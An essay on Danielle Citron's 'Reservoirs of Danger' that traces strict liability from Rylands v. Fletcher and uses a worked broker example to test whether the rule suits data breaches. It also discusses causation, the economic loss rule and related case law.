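# Danielle Keats Citron's "Reservoirs of Danger" (2007) and strict liability for data breaches

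## Rylands v. Fletcher and the comparison with databases

In *Reservoirs of Danger* (2007), the American law professor Danielle Keats Citron argued that firms holding large databases of sensitive personal information should pay for the harm that follows when it escapes, even if they guarded it carefully. The article appeared in the Southern California Law Review, volume 80, beginning at page 241. A draft was public by October 2006, when Nick Szabo attacked it on his blog, Unenumerated, and *Reservoirs of Data*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, recommended it to lay readers as a strong case.

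Citron took her rule from Rylands v. Fletcher, an English case of the 1860s about a burst reservoir. American courts at first resisted the rule as a threat to economic development, then embraced it once the economy had matured and disasters had made the danger plain. Citron argued that the law of databases had reached a similar point. She expected little help from legislatures and thought the ordinary rule of negligence could not keep up with fast-changing technology.

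All of this belongs to the law of torts, which are civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Suppose the hose on a washing machine bursts and the water brings down the ceiling of the flat below. Under negligence, the downstairs neighbour can recover damages only by showing that the machine's owner failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring a crack in the hose for months. Under strict liability, the owner must pay for the ceiling even if she took reasonable care, such as having a plumber check the machine the week before. The neighbour must still prove that the water came from her machine and did the damage. Courts decide most accident cases under negligence and would ordinarily decide this one the same way. Rylands is the most famous exception to that rule.

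### The burst reservoir

John Rylands needed more water for his steam-powered textile mill, so he hired a contractor to build a reservoir. The site was above the shafts of an abandoned coal mine, which were filled with soil and rubbish. Jed Shugerman (2000) recounts in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability* that in 1860 the water broke through the old workings and flooded the mines of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher, who abandoned them for good.

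According to the House of Lords' judgment in *Rylands v Fletcher*, the engineer and the contractor had apparently noticed the filled-up shafts and had not taken the care they might have. Rylands, whom Fletcher sued, took no part in the work and knew of no weakness. Because the law at the time did not hold a client liable for an independent contractor's negligence, Fletcher needed another ground for his claim.

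The first court found no ground for liability. The flooding was not trespass, because the water had reached Fletcher's mine indirectly, and it was not a nuisance, because a pond does not offend the senses. On appeal in 1866, Justice Blackburn, writing for a unanimous court, held that someone who gathers on his land, for his own ends, "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" bears the risk of failing to contain it. He is *prima facie* answerable (liable unless he can prove an excuse) for all the damage that naturally follows from its escape. The only excuses Blackburn allowed were the victim's own fault and perhaps an act of God. He compared the reservoir to cattle that eat a neighbour's corn, filth from a privy and fumes from an alkali works. In each case the owner has brought in something that is harmless while confined, knowing that it will do harm if it reaches the neighbour.

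The House of Lords upheld him on 17 July 1868, but Lord Cairns added a limit. If water had gathered through the ordinary use of the land and seeped downhill naturally, Fletcher could not have complained; it would have been up to him to leave a barrier. Rylands was liable because he had put his land to a "non-natural use", bringing in water that would not otherwise have been there. Lord Cranworth illustrated the distinction with two earlier mining cases. In one, a mine owner was not liable for water that percolated into the mine below. In the other, an owner who pumped extra water through his workings was liable even though he had not been negligent.

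Boston explains in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999) that later English judges took "natural" to mean ordinary or customary for the place. That confined the rule to exceptional uses of land, so it does not cover a washing machine, for example.

### The American reception

Massachusetts adopted the rule within two months of the Lords' decision, in a case about a city resident whose filthy stored water had seeped into a neighbour's well. Minnesota followed in 1872. New York's highest court rejected the rule in 1873, requiring proof of negligence in a claim over a steam boiler that had exploded because of a manufacturing defect. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," the court wrote, reasoning that the general good they brought compensated the injured neighbour. New Hampshire rejected the rule six months later and New Jersey in 1876. Pennsylvania's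 supreme court did the same in 1886 to protect the state's coal industry.

For most of the twentieth century, scholars relied on these northeastern cases to argue that American judges had rejected Rylands to shelter young industries, and that strict liability arrived only in the middle of the century, led by legal academics. But when Shugerman went back to the state reports, he counted fifteen states, plus the District of Columbia, that solidly accepted Rylands between the mid-1880s and the early 1910s. Nine more leaned towards it or a similar rule, five wavered, and only New Hampshire, Washington and Kentucky consistently rejected it.

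The count depends on how he sorted the cases. He counted a state as accepting Rylands if its courts cited the strict liability rule with approval, did not remark that American states generally disapproved of it, and did not cast doubt on it later in the period. He counted a state as rejecting it only if its courts said so explicitly. The leaning group includes Louisiana and Georgia, where courts had distinguished natural from artificial drainage without adopting Rylands, and Wisconsin, where the court called the case valid but did not apply it. Fifteen of the thirty-two states he classified were solid acceptances, just under half, so he reaches the "significant majority" he reports only by including the leaning states. Even without them, only three states were firmly opposed, which contradicts the older view that American states generally rejected Rylands.

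Shugerman attributed the timing to dam failures, above all the Johnstown Flood. The South Fork Dam, above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, held back a lake that a club of rich industrialists, including Andrew Carnegie, kept for recreation. The club had rebuilt the dam without engineers and ignored an engineer's warning in 1880 that it leaked and had no discharge pipe. The dam gave way in a storm on 31 May 1889, and some 20 million tons of water destroyed the town and killed more than 2,000 people. Survivors sued the club and failed. The real obstacle seems to have been that the club's corporate form protected its members' money, but the public and the press blamed the negligence rule. Two months after the flood, a writer in the American Law Review, one of the most influential legal periodicals in the country, recommended Rylands as the best answer yet given.

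The timing of later decisions suggests that the 1889 flood may have led courts to accept Rylands. One month before the flood, Ohio's highest court required proof of fault in a case about an exploding boiler. In January 1891, it applied Rylands to flooding caused by a coal company. Later that year, Pennsylvania's supreme court unanimously held a Carnegie company strictly liable for damage from its coke works, and three of the judges had changed their position since 1886. But timing alone doesn't prove that the flood caused these changes, and several states had moved toward the rule before 1889. California adopted it in March 1886, a month after a flood there.

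Shugerman strengthens his case by addressing the rival explanations. The trend continued through the severe depression of 1893 to 1897, which counts against the idea that prosperity had made judges generous to victims. The rule also held firm in Republican states, where it should have fared worse if anti-business populism had driven the trend.

Citron's history attributes strict liability to two causes, a mature economy and catastrophe. Her argument that the American economy can now bear strict liability for data breaches relies a good deal on the first, but Shugerman's evidence supports the second much better. His evidence also complicates her comparison of reservoirs with databases. In both Rylands and the Johnstown flood, somebody had plainly been careless, yet the negligence rule seemed to let the owner of the water go free. Neither was therefore a clear example of harm that care could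 not have prevented.

### From Rylands to the Restatement

The modern American version of the rule is in the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, publishes and that courts often follow. The first, in 1938, imposed strict liability for "ultrahazardous" activities. The Restatement (Second), issued in its final form in 1977, renamed the category. An abnormally dangerous activity is one that carries strict liability because serious risk remains despite reasonable care, and section 520 gives courts six factors for recognising one:

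- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
- (b) the likelihood that the resulting harm will be great;
- (c) the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
- (d) the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- (e) the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it goes on;
- (f) the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

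Factor (c) concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. Factors (d) and (e) carry on Lord Cairns's limit, since both concern whether the defendant's activity was unusual for its setting. Officially, a court weighs all six factors and no single one is required. Under a companion provision, section 519, a person who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable even if he "has exercised the utmost care", but only for the kind of harm that made it abnormally dangerous. Blasting is the textbook case, and Citron wanted courts to treat keeping sensitive databases the same way.

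### Data brokers and their breaches

A data holder is any organisation that keeps personal information about other people. A data broker is a firm that collects and sells information about people who are mostly not its customers. The magazine CFO reported that ChoicePoint, one of the largest brokers, supplied more than 50,000 businesses with names, Social Security numbers, birth dates, employment information and credit histories. Many American organisations accept a Social Security number as proof of identity, which makes a list of these numbers valuable to thieves.

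In February 2005 ChoicePoint disclosed a data breach (the loss, theft or unauthorised disclosure of personal information from a data holder). Fraudsters had set up fake small businesses, posed as customers and bought the records. ChoicePoint had known about the breach for more than four months before disclosing it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, estimated that it affected more than 163,000 people. ChoicePoint settled the FTC's charges by paying $10 million in civil penalties and $5 million in redress.

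Other disclosures followed quickly. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, listed disclosures by the payroll company PayMaxx, Bank of America, the LexisNexis subsidiary Seisint, several universities and the shoe retailer DSW. In *Reining in the Data Traders*, Ludington (2006) credited three breaches in 2005 with drawing public attention to the brokers' databases. The largest loss of Social Security numbers up to that time came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. In May 2006, the department disclosed that a burglar had taken a laptop with information on about 26.5 million veterans from an employee's home (Mark 2006, *VA Data Breach Stirs Washington*).

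Some of this apparent surge occurred because breaches had become more visible. In *Data Security Breaches*, a report for Congress, Tehan (2006) named a California law requiring data holders to notify the people affected as a major reason for the new awareness. Nobody can tell from the headlines how many earlier breaches went unannounced.

Citron cites one group of identity theft victims who lost an average of $16,971 in income and more than 600 hours of their time. At that average, ChoicePoint's $5 million redress fund would have covered the lost income of fewer than 300 people, though the FTC meant the fund for out-of-pocket expenses. Because the average covers only people whose identities thieves had used, it cannot simply be multiplied by the number of records in a breach, many of which may never be used.

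### The analogy, term by term

Citron compares stored data to stored water because both are useful to whoever collects them, harmless while contained, and destructive to outsiders once they escape. The parts of the comparison correspond as follows, where "data subject" means the person the information describes.

| Rylands v. Fletcher | Citron's comparison | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
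| Reservoir | Database | A reservoir sits on one piece of land; a database can fit on a laptop |
| Water | Personal data | Escaped water leaves the reservoir; a thief can copy data and leave the original in place |
| Mill owner | Data broker | Rylands stored water to run a mill; the broker sells what it stores |
| Neighbour | Data subject | Fletcher worked the mine next door; a data subject may never have heard of the broker |
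| Burst | Breach | The water flooded the mine by its own weight; leaked data needs someone to use it |

The first four rows don't undermine the moral basis of Blackburn's rule, and the fourth arguably strengthens it. Fletcher could at least have seen a reservoir being built, while someone whose Social Security number is in a broker's files usually had no say in its collection and has no way to inspect the broker's security. In both situations, one party gathers something dangerous for its own profit and a stranger bears the loss.

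The last row is harder because two other parties, one of them a criminal, act between the leak and the harm. A leaked number harms its owner only after a thief presents it to a lender as his own and the lender believes him. The lender, or a later debt collector, then reports the unpaid debt under the victim's name. In the ChoicePoint case, a criminal also acted before the leak, by tricking the company into selling the data. No one else acted between the escape of water from Rylands's reservoir and the flooding of Fletcher's mine. Szabo raised this difference as his first objection when he wrote about the draft on Unenumerated.

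## Why Citron preferred strict liability to negligence

After most leaks, a thief causes the harm, but victims can seldom find him or collect anything from him. That leaves the data holder as the party a court can reach, and under negligence it pays only if it was careless. In *Reservoirs of Danger*, Citron wanted to drop that condition. She had doubts about legislatures and about how well negligence could keep up with technology. She also believed a mature information economy could bear the stricter rule, and she found support for it in "many strains of contemporary tort theory". Her comparison with blasting and reservoirs adds another reason, that even a careful firm may leak data.

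### Courts or legislatures

Public choice theory assumes that people act out of self-interest in politics, as economists assume they do in markets. On this view, a few firms will organise against a law if each would lose a lot from it, but members of the public who would each gain a little mostly won't organise for it. Data brokers and data subjects fit this pattern well. A broker can work out what a security statute would cost it. Someone in the broker's files faces a small chance of loss, from a company they may never have heard of, and has little reason to write to a senator. Citron concluded that a meaningful response from public law (statutes and regulators) was as unlikely as it had been in the early Industrial Age.

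Her prediction has held up fairly well. Hurwitz (2016), in *Cyberensuring Security*, described American law on breaches as a "mish-mash" of rules for particular sectors, backed by a largely ineffective effort by the FTC. Solow-Niederman (2018), in *Beyond the Privacy Torts*, still thought legislation was unlikely to protect consumers in time. Like Citron, Solow-Niederman turned to judge-made law, but to duties of trust instead of strict liability. Breaches grew rapidly in scale and severity over two decades of legislative attention, according to *Economic Justice via Public Insurance*. Laws aimed at data brokers mostly take effect after the harm and leave victims to track down the brokers themselves, according to *The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction*.

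Weak laws don't prove that lobbying weakened them, since computer security is also technically hard to regulate. Even if Citron was right about legislatures, that bears only on who should act. Judges could adopt a better negligence rule just as easily as strict liability, so she needed a separate argument against negligence. Rustad, writing at about the same time, proposed a negligence duty to secure computer systems, under which victims could recover from companies whose lack of reasonable security had enabled the theft. Hurwitz did want strict liability, but he wanted Congress to create it, which Congress won't do if Citron's theory is right.

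### Reasonable care when technology keeps changing

Rustad built his duty on a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). Hand's test compares three quantities: *B*, the burden of a precaution; *P*, the probability of injury; and *L*, the size of the loss if the injury happens. A defendant who skipped the precaution was negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Precautions seldom eliminate a risk, so in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil reads *P* as the amount by which the precaution would have lowered the probability of harm. The test is then whether the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

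In a data breach case, a court has to estimate these quantities for a computer system as it stood on the day of the breach, perhaps years earlier. By the time the court rules, both attacks and defenses will have changed. A judgment that a firm should have encrypted its laptops gives the next firm little guidance about a form of fraud that nobody had tried when the case began. This is the natural reading of Citron's claim that negligence cannot cope with fast-changing technology.

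A good reply is that "reasonable care" is a flexible standard, which is useful when technology changes quickly. *The Duty of Data Security* compares a range of legal and private security frameworks and finds them converging on common requirements. It argues that the resulting duty is as clear as many other duties of reasonableness that courts enforce. If that is right, judges can ask whether the firm assessed its risks and followed good industry practice, without inventing a new standard for each attack.

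Even a clear standard doesn't help a victim who cannot show what the firm did. Hurwitz notes that attackers have usually been inside a system for several months before anyone detects them, and that they often control the monitoring tools too. Switching off a compromised computer, most people's first instinct, can erase the information in its memory that would show how the attacker got in. The defendant holds most of the evidence that survives. Miller, in *Navigating Data Security Challenges*, gives the difficulty of determining negligence as a reason for legislators to consider letting courts hold firms liable for breaches. This difficulty seems a sounder basis for Citron's complaint than the speed of technological change.

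### The risk that careful firms leave behind

Suppose courts could overcome all these problems of proof. Negligence would still leave victims with the cost of residual risk.

Hurwitz argues that no system is completely secure. He relies partly on the halting problem, a theorem in computer science, to infer that nobody can prove a program of any real complexity free of bugs. That overstates the theorem, which rules out a single method that works for every program but allows proofs about particular ones. His practical examples are more persuasive. Heartbleed and Shellshock were critical flaws in widely used software that skilled, security-conscious programmers had examined, in some cases for years. Glassman (2020) likewise treats software compromises as foreseeable and inevitable, and proposes strict liability for internet platforms whose failure could cause catastrophic economic damage.

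Residual risk alone can't justify strict liability, or strict liability would apply to almost everything. Driving leaves residual risk too, yet courts decide most collisions under negligence. The economic argument for strict liability also depends on the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity someone does, as distinct from how carefully they do it.

Weil illustrates the difference with car trips and dogs. Under negligence, a court can ask whether a driver was speeding, but it doesn't ask whether the trip was worth taking, which it would struggle to judge. A careful driver therefore has no financial reason to consider the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to go out. Under strict liability, she would have to consider it because she would pay for any injury she caused, and no judge would need to value her trip. Weil makes a similar point about the kind of activity people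 choose. Owners of rottweilers and poodles may both take reasonable care, but a rottweiler's bite is likely to do more damage.

A data broker decides how carefully to guard its files, but also how many people to keep files on, for how long, and whether to include full Social Security numbers or something less useful to a thief. Courts applying Hand's negligence test are much more likely to ask whether the broker guarded the files properly than whether it should have had them at all.

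### An invented broker

In a hypothetical example, a broker holds records on 1,000,000 people, and a breach would cost each of them $50, or $50 million in total. The chance of a breach is 4% a year, so the expected annual loss is $2 million. By spending $600,000 a year on security, the broker can cut the chance to 2% and the expected loss to $1 million.

Hand's test requires the precaution, because it costs $600,000 and prevents $1 million in expected harm. If courts apply the test accurately, the broker will buy the precaution to avoid paying an average of $2 million a year in damages. The broker then owes nothing for the breaches that still happen, and the victims bear $1 million a year in losses. Under strict liability the broker buys the same precaution, because security and damages together cost $1.6 million, less than the $2 million in damages it would pay otherwise. So far the two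 rules produce the same care and differ only in who pays for the remaining breaches.

If the business earns $1.2 million a year before these costs, it keeps $600,000 under negligence and continues. Under strict liability it loses $400,000 a year, so it must shrink or close. It could survive only by cutting down to a smaller set of records that each earn more than $2 a year, which is the expected loss per person without the precaution. In a database that small, the precaution would cost more than it saved. Economists would call this a good result unless the business also brings outsiders benefits it cannot charge for, because at full size it uses up $1.6 million to earn $1.2 million.

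Assuming that courts identify carelessness accurately is generous to the negligence rule. If victims can prove carelessness only one time in five, a broker that skips the precaution pays an average of $400,000 in damages, which is less than the $600,000 the precaution costs. The broker therefore skips it, and the negligence rule fails to secure even reasonable care.

| Yearly averages | Security | Damages | Loss left with victims | Broker's profit or loss |
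|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, accurate courts | $0.6 million | $0 | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Strict liability | $0.6 million | $1.0 million | $0 | –$0.4 million |
| Negligence, victims prove carelessness one time in five | $0 | $0.4 million | $1.6 million | $0.8 million |

The broker would buy the precaution if victims could prove carelessness more than 30% of the time. The threshold is higher in Weil's own example, where a $900 precaution removes a 1% risk of a $100,000 injury and so prevents $1,000 in expected harm. A self-interested defendant will pay for that precaution only if the chance of being held liable is above 90%. The invented broker's threshold is lower because, under negligence, the precaution both prevents half the breaches and clears the broker of blame for the other half.

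Negligence can also lead a business to produce too little. Weil reports an example by David Gilo and Ehud Guttel in which a factory can eliminate its pollution by raising its smokestack for $120. At low output the factory makes $1,000 and does $110 of harm, so Hand's test doesn't require the work. At high output it makes $1,100 and does $130 of harm, so the test does require it, and the factory is left with $980. The factory therefore keeps its output low and goes on polluting. Under strict liability it would make $890 at low output and $980 at high output, so it would produce more and stop polluting.

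The broker could avoid the precaution in the same way, by holding fewer than 600,000 records. The precaution would then prevent less than $600,000 in expected harm, so Hand's test would no longer require it. If earnings rise in proportion to the number of records, a broker just below that threshold would keep about $720,000 a year, more than the $600,000 it keeps with the full database and the precaution. But the expected loss to victims would rise from $1 million to about $1.2 million, even though the database would be smaller.

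### What the example assumes

The broker in the example earns $1.2 million a year and could face a bill for $50 million. If it has only $10 million, it can't lose more than that, so its expected bill under strict liability is $400,000 a year without the precaution and $200,000 with it. Because the precaution costs $600,000 and would save the broker only $200,000, the broker will skip it and stay in business, which defeats both purposes of the rule.

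Insurance could solve this problem if premiums reflected how well firms protected their data. Hurwitz centres his proposal on this idea. He argues that strict liability is itself a form of insurance, since the firm in effect insures the people it may harm. Under his scheme, an uninsured firm would pay a multiple of the damages set by statute, while an insured firm would pay only for losses that victims could prove. Insurers would also collect information about breaches and audit their customers' security.

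The example also assumes that victims can trace their losses to this broker, but another company may have lost the same Social Security numbers. Suppose only half the losses are traceable. Under strict liability, the precaution now saves the broker only $500,000 in damages, less than it costs. Under negligence, if carelessness is easy to prove, skipping the precaution would cost the broker $1 million in damages, so the broker would still buy it. Strict liability therefore improves care when carelessness is hard to prove, but it can do worse than negligence when the source of the leak is hard to prove.

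Finally, the example assumes that every victim loses $50. Real losses are much harder to value, and victims must still prove them under strict liability, which only removes the need to prove carelessness. Solove and Citron acknowledge in *Risk and Anxiety* that courts have struggled with the question of harm in data breach cases. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst told Harvard Law Today that some courts treat the risk of future harm as an injury and others do not. If courts leave out a large part of the harm, the broker's expected damages fall, just as they do when victims can't trace the leak.

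### Whether a mature industry can afford it

Citron argued that the maturing of the Industrial Revolution had helped persuade Americans that they "needed, and could afford" the Rylands rule, and that the Information Revolution was now similarly well established. But Shugerman's count of state decisions and the judges' stated reasons both suggest that disasters did more than prosperity to lead states to adopt the rule. According to *A Watershed Moment*, American courts used economic arguments in the 1870s and 1880s to defend negligence against Rylands. When state judges turned to strict liability around the end of the century, they relied on moral arguments about what one person owes another for harm.

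Affordability is also an odd test for a liability rule. The invented broker can't afford strict liability because its database costs other people more than it earns, and the industry's age doesn't change that. A better argument for waiting is that a young industry may later produce large benefits that its early earnings don't reflect, and full liability would put it out of business before then. Citron's history gives a reason to think the data industry no longer needed this protection by 2007, but it doesn't show that the industry should pay for harm it took reasonable care to prevent.

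### Fairness between those who impose risks and those who bear them

The legal scholar George Fletcher later made moral arguments similar to the judges'. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), he objected to treating tort law mainly as a tool for reducing the cost of accidents. He wanted courts to look only at the two parties in front of them and the risks each had imposed on the other.

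Under Fletcher's principle, a victim has a right to recover for harm from a "nonreciprocal" risk, one greater in degree and different in kind from the risks the victim imposes on the defendant. Two pilots flying near each other create roughly equal risks of a collision, so neither should have to pay the other unless one flies negligently. A pilot also endangers the people living below, who pose no comparable danger to the plane. If the plane crashes into a house, the owner should recover even if the pilot was careful. The defendant may still have an excuse, for example that nobody could have known of the danger, but the social value of flying is irrelevant to liability.

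Fletcher thought that neither "likely to do mischief" nor "non-natural use" adequately explained the result in Rylands, since water in a household pipe will also do mischief if it escapes. In his view, the defendant was liable because he had built a reservoir in mining country and exposed his neighbours to a danger unlike any they posed to him. If he had built it in textile country, among other mills and reservoirs, the risks would have been mutual, and Fletcher thought the case would have been decided differently.

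In Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co., a 1910 Minnesota case, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm, and the ship did $500 of damage to the dock. The court agreed that staying was reasonable, since setting out to sea would have been foolhardy, but it still made the shipowner pay. The case is useful for Citron because it separates whether the defendant behaved well from who should bear the loss. A careful data broker could accept that it owes compensation without admitting wrongdoing.

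Fletcher's principle fits data brokers well because a broker exposes the people in its files to identity theft, while they expose it to no similar risk. Under the rival approach, which Fletcher called the "paradigm of reasonableness", victims must absorb a risk whenever taking it makes the community as a whole better off. The invented broker's business as a whole fails that test because it earns $1.2 million a year at a cost of $1.6 million. If it earned $2 million, it would pass, and the people in its files would have to absorb $1 million a year in losses for a business whose profits they don't share.

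Fletcher's theory fits less certainly on the size of the risk. Fletcher also held that people must put up with the ordinary background risks of living together. In the example, each person's expected loss is only $1 a year once the broker has taken the precaution, and a court might treat that as a background risk. But averages are a poor guide here, because identity theft can cost one victim thousands of dollars and another nothing. Fletcher's own homeowner also faces only a very small chance that a plane will hit the house.

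Weil would keep a negligence rule where the victim dealt voluntarily with the injurer, because in a well-functioning market the price can reflect the risk. The argument for strict liability is therefore weaker against a shoe shop, whose customers chose to deal with it, than against ChoicePoint, since most of the people in its files had made no such choice. But it is perhaps not much weaker, because customers cannot tell how well the shop protects its card records.

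## Objections from critics and obstacles in court

Under strict liability, the victim of a data breach would not have to prove carelessness, but she would still have to prove the rest of her case. Suppose a broker leaks a woman's Social Security number and a thief uses it to borrow $5,000. The lender reports the unpaid debt under her name, and she spends $800 and several weeks clearing her record. To collect from the broker under Citron's rule, she must persuade a court that keeping the database was abnormally dangerous and that the leak was the proximate cause of her trouble, meaning it was connected closely enough for the law to hold the broker liable. Even then she can lose because of her own dealings with the data holder, or because the law doesn't compensate her kind of loss.

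### Which databases are dangerous enough

In his October 2006 post on Unenumerated, Szabo objected that nearly every organisation, and many individuals, hold data that a criminal could use to hurt someone. Under section 520, such common usage counts against strict liability. Szabo doubted that anyone could write a rule that covered the big brokers but not everyone else. If courts limited strict liability to Social Security numbers, he expected firms to switch to other identifiers, such as legal names, which are often even weaker proof of identity, and identity theft to increase as a result.

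That forecast seems overstated, since a lender loses money when it lends to an impostor and has good reason not to accept a name alone. The boundary problem is more serious. The Restatement's commentary on explosives suggests one answer. It treats storing them as uncommon because comparatively few people do it, even though much construction depends on it. Similarly, few businesses keep files on millions of strangers, though almost every business has a customer list. A court would still have to decide how many records, and of what kind, make a database abnormally dangerous. A judge deciding one case at a time would struggle to justify any particular number, whereas a legislature can just pick one.

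Szabo also argued that data can escape on laptops and tiny storage devices in ways no organisation can control, so strict liability would end an indispensable business. The lack of control partly helps Citron's case, because under section 520, risk that remains despite reasonable care weighs in favour of strict liability.

### The thief and the lender

Szabo's main objection was that the thief and the lender both act between the leak and the harm. He wrote that in every earlier case of strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, nobody had acted between the activity and the harm. He added that attempts to hold gun sellers liable for murders had failed, although fewer steps separate a gun seller from a murder than a data holder from a typical identity theft. Adam Shostack's favourable post on the Shostack + Friends Blog was one sentence long and did not discuss causation.

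Szabo was wrong about the precedents. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978), decided by the Supreme Court of Alaska, four young men broke into an explosives store outside Anchorage and set off about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings, some more than two miles away. The companies responsible for the store argued that the thieves' deliberate act relieved them of liability. The court disagreed and held them strictly liable. Thieves had broken into their stores at least six times before, so another break-in was not extraordinary, and an explosion at the site was the very danger that storing explosives created.

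Two later cases, both about stolen explosives set off far from where they had been stored, reached the opposite result. In *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc.* (1981), about forty sticks of dynamite disappeared from a plant in Kentucky. Three weeks later, an explosion at a house a hundred miles away killed a twelve-year-old boy. The Indiana Supreme Court assumed that the company had stored the dynamite negligently, but held that the theft, the journey, the preparation and the bombing together relieved the company of liability. The court expressly limited its decision to those facts, and one judge dissented.

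In *Washington State University v. Industrial Rock Products, Inc* (1984), the Court of Appeals of Washington dealt with strict liability directly. A quarry worker had apparently stolen explosives from his employer, and they blew up in a student dormitory some 300 miles away. The court applied section 519's limit on the kind of harm covered, so strict liability for storing explosives covered only harm to people and property within range of an explosion at the storage site.

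A data thief also takes what he steals and uses it elsewhere, so the facts of these two cases look closer to a data breach than those of the Alaskan case. But the Washington court's reasoning favours Citron. Explosives can kill people where they are stored, and a distant bombing is a separate danger, whereas the main danger in storing Social Security numbers is that someone will obtain and misuse them. Identity theft is therefore exactly the kind of harm that would justify strict liability. A federal appeals court made a similar point in Remijas v. Neiman Marcus, a case that Solove and Citron discuss, when it asked why hackers would "break into a store's database" if not to make fraudulent charges or assume customers' identities sooner or later.

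The lender is harder to deal with, because none of the explosives cases required a second, independent party to be fooled before anyone was hurt. Some courts accept such chains in ordinary breach suits. Inside Class Actions' *California District Court Dissects Data Breach Case Allowing Some Claims to Proceed* (2022) describes a suit against the phone company Mint. A criminal used stolen customer data to move a man's number to another carrier, then used his phone service to steal $466,000 in cryptocurrency. Mint argued that the criminals' acts broke the chain of causation, but the judge let the claims proceed. According to the passage of the ruling that the law firm Severson quotes, the thief began draining the account 71 minutes after taking over the number, and at most a few days after the breach.

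Few identity thefts can be traced this clearly. The customer also alleged that Mint had bypassed the PIN check on his account when it released his number. If so, Mint both leaked the data and accepted false proof of identity, which would make it a natural defendant under both Szabo's theory and Citron's.

Szabo wanted liability to fall on organisations that accept Social Security numbers as proof of identity, and on those that report or try to collect the resulting false debts. These organisations know that the numbers leak and could switch to secure passwords, and victims can usually identify them. This is a good answer for the woman with the false loan, and it spares her from tracing the number to a particular leak. According to *Economic Justice via Public Insurance*, breaches each year expose more sets of Americans' personal information than there are adults in the country, often several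 times over.

Szabo's remedy doesn't help people who are harmed by a breach without being impersonated, such as users of the dating site Ashley Madison whose extramarital affairs were exposed. Lenders also can't control how many files a broker keeps. Courts could hold both firms liable, and if lenders stopped trusting Social Security numbers, the broker's share of the damages would shrink because a leaked number would be worth less to a thief.

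### Customers and strangers

Mark Geistfeld (2017), in *Protecting Confidential Information Entrusted to Others in Business Transactions*, noted another limit on Citron's rule. Section 24(a) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's later summary of tort law, denies strict liability to people who come into contact with an abnormally dangerous activity to get some benefit from it. This arguably excludes a shopper who hands over a card to buy shoes, but it doesn't exclude a person whose details a broker has bought from someone else. Citron's rule therefore suits brokers holding strangers' data much better than shops holding their customers' data.

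Credit bureaus are a borderline case. Kesan and Hayes, in *Liability for Data Injuries*, point out that the customers of Equifax, which lost records on 143 million Americans in 2017, include banks that want to check on borrowers. A borrower benefits somewhat, because these checks may help her get a loan, but she never sought out Equifax. She probably counts as a stranger, although a bureau could argue otherwise.

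Geistfeld instead based strict liability for customers' data on the difficulty of proving carelessness. He compared a data breach to an exploding soft-drink bottle. People hurt by such bottles could rarely show what had gone wrong at the bottling plant, and American courts eventually made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. The Supreme Court of Alaska gave the same reason for strict product liability in a footnote to its explosives decision. On this approach, a customer's dealings with the shop are a reason to hold it to its duty rather than an obstacle, since she has entrusted it with information and can't check how it looks after it.

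The comparison between a breach and an exploding bottle is imperfect because a breach is weaker evidence of fault. A sound bottle doesn't normally explode in a customer's hand, so the explosion is good evidence of a defect, but a skilled attacker can get past a careful firm. Strict liability would still solve the problem of proof, but it would also make firms pay for breaches that no reasonable precaution would have stopped. Anyone who objects to that could prefer a narrower remedy, such as making the firm prove that it was careful.

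Contract law has not given customers a guarantee of data security either. Between December 2007 and March 2008, hackers stole up to 4.2 million card numbers from the grocery chain Hannaford. In 2009, a federal judge in Maine held that a jury could find that a grocery sale includes an implied promise to take reasonable care of card data. He refused to find a promise to protect the data against every intrusion, and gave the example of a robber holding the store's computer staff at gunpoint.

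An August 2026 decision about Rivers Casino in Philadelphia gave the plaintiffs even less. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Philadelphia Casino Data Breach* (2026), they had alleged that they expected their data to be secure, but not that the casino had contractually agreed to secure it, and the casino's privacy policy disclaimed any guarantee.

### Purely financial losses

The woman with the false loan has lost money and time, but nobody has injured her or damaged her property. Her claim therefore faces the economic loss rule, which often bars tort claims for purely financial loss. LaBranche (2021), in *The Economic Loss Doctrine & Data Breach Litigation*, explains the rule with an example from the legal scholar Eileen Silverstein. A company neglects a transformer box, and a telephone pole falls through a factory roof. The factory's owner can recover for the roof, and the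 injured workers can recover for their injuries. The other workers, who lose only their wages while the factory is shut, cannot recover them.

The rule is meant to encourage people to settle financial risks in advance by contract and to protect defendants from unlimited claims by people they could not have foreseen. LaBranche argues that neither purpose applies to data breaches, and that courts should presume breach victims have the kind of special relationship with the data holder that exempts them from the rule. The argument is especially convincing for brokers. The people in a broker's files had no contract in which to bargain over security, and the broker can hardly claim they were unforeseeable when it holds a list of their names.

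States disagree about whether organisations have a common-law duty to protect other people's data. According to a defence-side article in Illinois Lawyer Now, Illinois has no such general duty, and its economic loss rule would bar the usual claims anyway. In Dittman v. UPMC (2018), however, Pennsylvania's supreme court recognised a duty to protect sensitive data that an organisation collects and stores, and allowed recovery for purely financial loss.

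Citron's proposal faces another obstacle besides the economic loss rule. Section 519 of the Restatement (Second) imposes strict liability for harm to "the person, land or chattels of another" (chattels are movable belongings), and a false debt is not harm to any of these. The Restatement (Third) also limits the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to physical harm. So a judge who agreed with Citron that keeping a large database is abnormally dangerous would still have to extend the doctrine to a new kind of loss before the woman could recover her $800.

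### Risk and anxiety as harm

Many breach victims can't show even a financial loss, because no thief has used their data yet. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. Victims must then prove harm again as part of the tort claim.

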